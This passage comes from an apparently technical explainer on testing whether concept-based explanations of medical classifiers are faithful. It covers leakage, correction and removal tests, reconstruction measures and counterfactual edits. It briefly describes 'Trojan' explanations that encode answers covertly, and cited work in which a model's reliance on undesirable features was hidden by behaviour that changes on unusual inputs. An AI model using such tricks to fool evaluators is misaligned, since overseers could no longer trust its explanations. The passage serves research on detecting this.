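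Akash and colleagues conclude that the evidence the classifier relies on, inside the lesion, was still intact. They did not report removing the interior separately, so this is an inference, but it fits the results. The explanation may therefore be at fault for the poor match with what dermatologists look at. An alignment score would be equally low if the classifier did use the border, so it can't show whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault.

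### What selecting by alignment hides

Suppose a classifier relies on ink and plaque, and the experts marked plaque, scale and erythema. One explanation method lists ink, plaque and hair, with a precision@3 of 0.33. Another lists plaque, scale and erythema, with a precision@3 of 1. A developer who chooses the method that agrees more with the experts will pick the second and won't learn that the classifier relies on ink.

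Tuning a method to raise its alignment score has the same effect, as does removing non-clinical words from the vocabulary. SkinCon's concepts describe lesions, so a method restricted to them must omit ink or label it as a skin sign. The worse the model's reasons are, the further a faithful method falls behind on alignment. Before rejecting a method for low alignment, a developer should look at the concepts that didn't match and edit some images to test whether the model responds to those concepts.

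In practice, different explanation methods also score best on the two criteria. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of explaining predictions from intensive-care records. They assessed plausibility by whether the highlighted measurements were abnormal on a standard scale of organ failure, and faithfulness by how much the prediction changed after they replaced those measurements.

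For one of Yeo and colleagues' prediction models, an existing method called WinIT had higher plausibility (an AUROC of 0.611) than their own method, TI-SAE (0.589). But replacing the measurements that WinIT highlighted changed the prediction less than half as much as replacing those that TI-SAE highlighted (0.030 compared with 0.076). For another prediction model, TI-SAE scored higher on both measures. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the organ-failure scale is only a rough substitute for a clinician's judgement.

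### What agreement does support

Alignment is still useful evidence that a model detects concepts correctly, especially if a list ranked by probability scores higher than the diagnosis-only list. Even the ruler model's list could describe the skin accurately. A clinician who only wants help spotting visible signs could use it, as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the diagnosis.

Clinicians also need concept names to have their usual meaning, and faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee that. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss text classifiers that select some words and then predict from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selection faithful because the predictor receives no other input. But the selection stage could predict the class itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by picking commas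 for one class and full stops for another. A reader would assume the content of the words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether they could predict classifiers' decisions from the positions of the words selected as explanations, without seeing the words themselves. On news articles with four topics, the predictions were correct 35–42% of the time for three systems, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the answer, although the experiment doesn't prove that the classifiers used it.

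If a concept score called "scale" rises whenever a ruler is in the picture, its contribution to the diagnosis may be calculated correctly and still mislead the dermatologists who read it. Expert labels can expose this if the test images include some with a ruler but no scaly skin and some with scaly skin but no ruler. Where clinicians have to take concept names at face value, agreement with experts is necessary in the sense that each score must follow the sign it is named after. Per-concept accuracy tests this more directly than recall on a patient's list.

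Agreement with experts is the strongest evidence of faithfulness when the diagnosis can depend only on the concepts, because the ruler model could not then bypass them. *ShifaMind* (2026), which assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes, has no direct path from its representation of the text to the diagnosis. In such a design, if the concepts ranked highest by contribution are correct, that comes much closer to showing that the model used them.

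Even so, the text representation in *ShifaMind* scales the concept features up or down, so it can influence the result indirectly. Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe, known as leakage, and a ruler could affect the diagnosis that way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that models described as interpretable by design need the same faithfulness tests as other models.

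### Whether people can judge faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking experts whether an explanation looks faithful can't replace such tests, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, also warns that visual inspection can't distinguish a plausible explanation from a correct one.

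People often disagree about which concept explanation is more useful. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed people an image with the top five concepts from each of two concept bottleneck models and asked which explanation was more useful. The raters were mostly students, and the images showed birds, objects and scenes. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons. They were unanimous on 31.4% of them, counting "equally good" and "equally bad" as the same answer. Choosing among the four answers at random would have produced about 16%.

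The researchers ranked the concepts in every list by contribution, so the lists were equally accurate about the order of contributions in the final layer. The top five may have covered more of the total for some models than for others. A majority of raters still preferred one model's explanation in 68.8% of the comparisons. They were probably responding to plausibility, meaning how relevant the concepts looked.

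Karadag and colleagues then used five AI models as judges to extend the ratings to further systems. The judges' combined scores matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences, compared with 50% expected by chance. The instructions told the judges to assess "Concept Faithfulness" by whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance" or, in the version for direct comparisons, whether a human expert would assign similar importance. Both wordings describe plausibility, so a model that relied on ink and correctly listed it would lose points. Karadag and colleagues do caution that a top ranking doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful.

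Yeo and colleagues showed four experienced specialist clinicians 50 pairs of written explanations for predictions of death in intensive care and asked which explanation in each pair was more faithful. The clinicians' agreement was no better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of −0.06.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement was also poor on the other two questions, at 0.04 for reasoning in terms of clinical concepts and 0.18 for usefulness in deciding what to do next. One clinician called 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons a tie, while another called none a tie. The majority verdict was a tie in 42 cases, so there may have been little difference to detect. The clinicians also judged faithfulness in a narrower sense, by whether the text of each explanation matched the analysis behind it, which they could read. They were not asked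 whether the analysis matched the model, and they had no way to know.

Wording can also change a rating while the underlying analysis stays the same. In the same study, an AI judge picked which of two explanations showed better reasoning about clinical concepts. It chose TI-SAE's explanation over an older method's by 33 to 15, with two ties. Without TI-SAE's concept names, the result was 24 to 23. When a language model first grouped the older method's highlighted measurements into named concepts, the older method won 39 to 11.

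Measuring whether an explanation helps people make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

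## Tests of faithfulness to run beside the alignment scores

To find out whether a model uses the concepts it lists, an evaluator has to change something and see how the output responds, or test whether the concepts are enough to reproduce the output. Medical imaging researchers rarely do either. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical models that explain an image by its resemblance to typical examples, found only four studies that tested faithfulness.

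| Test | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replaces predicted concepts with correct ones | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
| Removal or addition | Weakens or strengthens a concept inside the model | Change in the model's output |
| Reconstruction | Recalculates the output from the concepts alone | Gap between the recalculated and actual outputs |
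| Counterfactual input | Changes the concept in the photograph or text | Whether the explanation lists the concepts with the largest effects |

### Correcting the concepts

Correcting concept scores works as a faithfulness test for a CBM because the model's diagnosis depends on those scores. The evaluator replaces a wrong score with the correct value, reruns the final layer and compares the accuracy before and after.

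Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran this test on two models for Derm7pt. One learned its concepts from clinicians' labels, and the other was a label-free CBM, which uses CLIP's matching of images and text.

| Concepts corrected per image | Accuracy, clinicians' labels | Accuracy, label-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Up to 1 | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 | 73.6% | 60.0% |
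| Up to 5 | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.8% |

The first model's gain shows that its diagnoses depend on the concept values. The label-free model did worse when given the true values, so its final layer must have been using something in the scores other than whether each concept was present.

A model can also fail to improve for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Its vocabulary may lack a concept that the diagnosis requires, or the annotators' values may be wrong. If annotators missed erythema on dark skin, for instance, correcting the model to match them would introduce their error.

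### How accurate concepts can leak

Concept scores can leak extra information about the diagnosis even if the model detects every concept correctly. Suppose half of the psoriasis images and half of the eczema images in a dataset show scale, so that the presence of scale says nothing about which disease a patient has. A model gives "scale" these scores:

| | Scale present | Scale absent |
|---|---|---|
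| Psoriasis | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Eczema | 0.75 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels scale correctly on every image. But each disease has its own pair of scores, so a decision tree could predict the diagnosis from the exact score. Comparing the concept with expert labels would not reveal this problem.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by comparing how much information a concept's predicted score and its true label carry about the diagnosis. In this example, the label carries no such information, while the score identifies the disease completely. The paper also measures whether one concept's score carries extra information about other concepts. Both measures strongly predicted how models responded to corrections.

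Missing concepts are one cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes, so during training the model may learn to encode that information in the score for grade. A doctor's correction to the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Other causes include weak training on the concept labels and scores that can take any value. A hard CBM, which passes on only "present" or "absent", removes the extra decimals, but it can still mark scale as present because the image contains a ruler.

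One way to detect leakage is to "correct" a model with its own answers, rounded to present or absent. This changes no concept, so accuracy should stay the same if there is no leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this on pictures of invented robots. For a label-free CBM with concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the affected images fell by 7.8 percentage points, whether they used the model's own answers or the true ones, so the loss came from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values were. For a CBM trained on the true concepts, using its own answers did not change accuracy, while using the true values raised it by 25.4 points.

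Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the loss to leakage, but some of the lost information, such as how pronounced a feature was, may have been legitimate. Their procedure also replaces a label-free score with an extreme value, which could itself disturb the final layer.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Each label is as common as before but carries no information about its image, so a model that still diagnoses well must be getting its information some other way. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains two simple classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the predicted scores. If the predicted scores give better diagnoses, they contain information that the true concepts don't.

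A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues applied the measures of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, and ECBM had almost no leakage (0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard CBM). But ECBM predicts directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, so it can make those predictions without leaking information through the concepts.

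### Limiting leakage with fewer concepts

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to control leakage by limiting how many concepts contribute to each prediction. Without this limit, if the vocabulary is large, the final layer can combine concept scores to reconstruct the network's original features, and the concepts' names hardly matter.

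Their model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from an already trained classifier:

1. A sparse autoencoder separates the classifier's activations into units that each respond to a recurring pattern.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each unit after seeing images that activate it and images that don't.
3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the concepts.

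De Santis and colleagues then limit the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution. In the earlier psoriasis example, the contributions were 0.90, −0.60, 0.45, 0.16 and 0.09. Their absolute values add up to 2.20. The largest three cover only 89% of that total and the largest four cover 96%, so the count for that prediction is four.

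M-CBM reached 72.8% accuracy with an average of five contributing concepts on ISIC2018, a collection of dermatoscope images with seven diagnoses. A label-free CBM under the same limit reached 61.4%, and the original classifier reached 79.4%.

De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random words. On bird photographs, M-CBM's real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts contributed, but the advantage largely disappeared at ten or more. Random words still scored far above chance under tight limits on the number of contributing concepts, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage.

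In the original version of VLG-CBM, the annotation software looks for each concept only in images of the class it belongs to. A concept that is positive for only one species is practically a label for that species, so random words used as concepts nearly matched the unrestricted network with just one or two concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues therefore compared M-CBM with a version of VLG-CBM that looks for every concept in every image.

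### Removing or adding a concept inside the model

Removal and addition also work for explanations of finished classifiers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, gave an early general statement of this test. They change a network's internal representation h and average the resulting difference in output over many inputs. To add a concept, they move h slightly in the concept's direction, v. To remove it, they make the smallest change that brings the concept's activation to zero:

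h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Suppose h = (3, 1) and the direction for erythema is (1, 1). The formula gives h′ = (1, −1), which has no erythema component. But if the direction for scale is (1, 0), the activation of scale also falls, from 3 to 1, so any change in the diagnosis could be due to either concept.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, compared three ways of erasing concepts. One method, based on SpLiCE, first rewrites the embedding as a sum of concepts. For two of their classifiers, this rewriting often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they dropped the method for those classifiers. An evaluator should always run the procedure once without erasing a concept, to check whether the prediction changes.

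Removing concepts one at a time can also miss those that matter together. Canizales and colleagues searched for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction. For some photographs of ships, they had to erase both "bay" and "countryside" to change it. Checking combinations soon takes a lot of computation, since a vocabulary of 48 concepts has 1,128 pairs and 17,296 sets of three.

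*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) rejects deletion tests as too unreliable to use. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may produce a representation unlike any in the network's training, making the network's behaviour unpredictable. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by making it behave differently on such unrealistic inputs.

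Comparing with random removals addresses part of this objection. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes the top n concepts and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen concepts with positive contributions. If the top concepts matter more, removing them should damage the prediction more. The paper also runs the reverse test, keeping only the top n concepts to check whether the prediction holds.

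Without such a control, a large drop can be hard to interpret. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sets every concept with a score above a threshold to zero. At the lowest threshold, 0.1, the AUC for diagnosis fell from 86.67% to 70.21%. This shows that the diagnosis depends on the concept layer, but that threshold removes nearly every detected concept, so the result doesn't show whether the highest-ranked ones matter most.

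The faithfulness test in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) is partly circular. It expresses the score for a class as a sum of concept contributions, subtracts the largest and reports the drop, which must equal the amount subtracted. The size of the drop shows how concentrated the explanation is, but the test never runs CLIP on a changed input.

Li and colleagues compared several faithfulness measures on a small language model, each combining a type of perturbation with a way to measure the change in output. The measures agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.5, so evaluators using different measures could rank the same concepts differently. The measures correlated weakly with readability, which reflects how coherent a concept looks to people, at 0.0 to 0.3.

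### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to leave the model unchanged and measure how well the explanation reproduces its output. This requires a surrogate, a rule that turns the concepts back into class scores. They studied methods that discover concepts automatically and give each one a direction in the network's representation and an importance for each class.

They identify three faults in earlier surrogates:

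- The calculation is too complex. One surrogate trains an extra network with a million parameters, which can do work that a person reading the explanation could not.
- The surrogates ignore the importance values, so wrong importances don't affect the result.
- The measures consider only the predicted or correct class and ignore errors in the others.

Their own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), uses a weighted sum. The rebuilt score for class i is

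ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik · p_k

where p_k is the strength of concept k in the image and α_ik is its importance for class i. SURF reports the average error in the class scores and, separately, half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities. If the model gives three diseases probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they had built so that their relative faithfulness was already known. The perfect explanation was the classifier's own final weights. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. The table shows the probability error, which should be zero for the perfect explanation and rise with each randomisation.

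| Explanation | C-SHAP surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

The C-SHAP surrogate, which uses an extra network, scored the completely random explanation best. The ICE surrogate did not detect the random importances. With SURF, the explanation with random importances still matched the model's top class 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top class is a poor test of faithfulness.

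Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven explanation methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. Probability error ranged from 0.195 for the best method, a sparse autoencoder, to 0.932 for the worst. ICE matched the model's top class on 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628. On a second task, estimating age from faces, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

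Reconstruction also misses some problems. Directions that nobody can interpret can get a perfect score, as the classifier's own weights do, and a concept can have the wrong name even when the error is low. SURF also covers only the final layer. For a CBM with a linear final layer, reconstruction succeeds by design, even if the concept scores leak. Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for faithfulness checks, but Jacovi and Goldberg would test such models anyway.

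Short lists are also hard to judge by how closely they reproduce the full score, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the psoriasis example, the five contributions add up to 1.00. The two largest positive ones, scale and plaque, add up to 1.35, an error of 0.35. The two most probable concepts, plaque and erythema, add up to 0.61, an error of 0.39. The errors are almost equal, although scale and plaque contribute more than twice as much. An evaluator who rebuilds a score from the top k concepts should therefore also report the share of the total absolute contribution that those concepts cover.

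### Changing the input and comparing effects

A counterfactual test changes the case itself, such as by erasing a ruler from a photograph. *Walk the Talk?* applies the idea to language models and defines three quantities:

- The causal effect of a concept is how far the model's answer probabilities move when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change.
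- The explanation-implied effect is the proportion of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.
- Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question. It is high if explanations often mention influential concepts and rarely mention the others.

The medical test used 30 exam questions that describe a patient. GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question and rewrote it with one of them removed. Each tested model then answered every version 50 times. A statistical model pooled information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

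Average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. The 90% intervals are wide because there were so few questions (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models is uncertain.

In the question where Claude never mentioned the patient's mental status, the patient is a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and shows signs of an eating disorder. The table gives results for three of the question's concepts.

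| Information removed | Effect on Claude's answer | Mentioned by Claude | Effect on GPT-4o's answer | Mentioned by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations mentioned the two weaker influences almost every time and scored −0.27 for faithfulness on the whole question, though the interval includes zero. GPT-4o scored 0.13, but all three of its effects are tiny, and the score is a correlation, which doesn't measure the size of effects. Evaluators should therefore look at effect sizes as well as the correlation.

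The test can also mislead if concepts overlap. If a patient's notes mention both a rash and a cream for the rash, the model can infer whichever one is removed from the one that remains, so neither appears to matter. *Walk the Talk?* acknowledges that its method doesn't always handle correlated concepts and that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in the edits.

Photographs are harder to edit than text. Erasing a ruler is fairly simple, but removing scale from skin without changing the skin's colour and texture is harder. As a control, the evaluator can make an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the picture and subtract its effect.

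### What synthetic benchmarks can settle

If corrections don't help on clinical data, the labels may be wrong, a concept may be missing, or the model may ignore its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues separate these possible causes using pictures of cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. They chose the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they know which concepts matter and can leave one out deliberately.

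When the vocabulary contained the right concepts, correcting a standard CBM's concept predictions raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary neural network. In another experiment, the training images contained only six of the ten foot shapes. The classification rule depended on whether feet were pointy or flat, but the vocabulary listed only the six individual shapes, so it couldn't describe an unfamiliar foot as either. Even after the researchers corrected every listed concept, the CBM was right about only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. With the complete vocabulary, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the missing concept explains most of the gap. This would be hard to show with patient data.

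Knowing what was missing also made it possible to check whether a model used the information it contained. CEM, one of the other designs, represents each concept with a vector instead of a number. A separate classifier trained on those vectors identified the unfamiliar feet as pointy or flat with 99% accuracy, but CEM's own final layer made little use of that information. Finding a concept in a model's representation is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

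The benchmark also shows that the source of the corrections matters. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model was guessing about whether robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An evaluator who uses a language model to correct concepts could wrongly conclude that a CBM doesn't respond to corrections.

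The robots are much simpler than patients, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower on real data. They expect a finding to carry over when a real task shares the mechanism behind it, and the drop after correcting label-free concepts reappeared on Derm7pt. Knowing the rule for the labels doesn't show how a trained network computes its answer, so the faithfulness tests are still necessary.

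### Reading the two kinds of result together

An evaluator can put alignment and faithfulness on the same scale by scoring the explanation's list of concepts twice, first against the concepts that experts marked and then against the concepts with the largest measured effects on the diagnosis.

Suppose the experts marked plaque, scale and erythema in image A, but the photograph also shows a ruler, an ink mark and some crust. The vocabulary now has 14 concepts, including "ruler" and "ink". The evaluator edits out each visible feature in turn, records how much each model's psoriasis score changes, and keeps the three features with the largest effects for each model. The expert reference and the model's edit-based reference then have three concepts each, so recall@3 can reach 1 against either.

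| Pattern | Top three in the explanation | Three largest effects | Recall@3, experts | Recall@3, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | plaque, scale, crust | scale, plaque, crust | 0.67 | 1 |
| High for experts only | plaque, scale, erythema | ruler, ink, plaque | 1 | 0.33 |
| High for effects only | ruler, ink, plaque | ruler, ink, plaque | 0.33 | 1 |
| Low on both | nodule, scar, papule | ruler, plaque, crust | 0 | 0 |

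Chance recall is 3/14, or 0.21, and a random list would contain at least one of the three reference concepts 55% of the time. A recall of 0.33 on one image is therefore no evidence of agreement.

**High scores on both** alignment and faithfulness mean that the explanation lists mostly what the experts saw and that those features affect the diagnosis. This is the best of the four results, but the evaluator should still check for leakage. The explanation may also not help its users. *Deep Prototype Learning* describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding its explanations did not significantly reduce it further.

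The list scores high only against the expert annotations. It describes the skin but omits the ruler and the ink, which affected the diagnosis most. Before calling the list unfaithful, the evaluator should remove scale and erythema together, in case the model can rely on either one when the other is missing. If removing both still has little effect on the diagnosis, the list is unfaithful for this image.

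**If scores are high only for effects**, the explanation is probably faithful, and the ruler indicates a shortcut that the developers need to fix. If the unmatched concept had been crust, the experts might have missed it, and the labels would need rechecking.

**If alignment and faithfulness are both low**, the list describes neither the patient nor the model's behaviour. Evaluation errors, such as a reversed sort order or a lost "NOT", can also lower both scores, so they are worth ruling out first.

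The evaluator should measure the effects independently of the ranking. If a linear model ranks concepts by contribution and the evaluator measures effects by setting the same scores to zero, recall against the effects is 1 by construction. Editing the photograph instead of the scores avoids this.

Comparing the two references directly also shows whether the model relies on the concepts the experts marked, regardless of which explanation method the developers chose. Two of the three largest effects in the first row belong to expert-marked concepts, compared with only one of the three in each of the other rows.

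With many patients, the evaluator should average the two recalls and also count how many patients fall into each pattern. Averages of 0.67 on both could mean that every list matched both the experts and the effects moderately well, or that half the lists matched only the experts and the other half only the effects.
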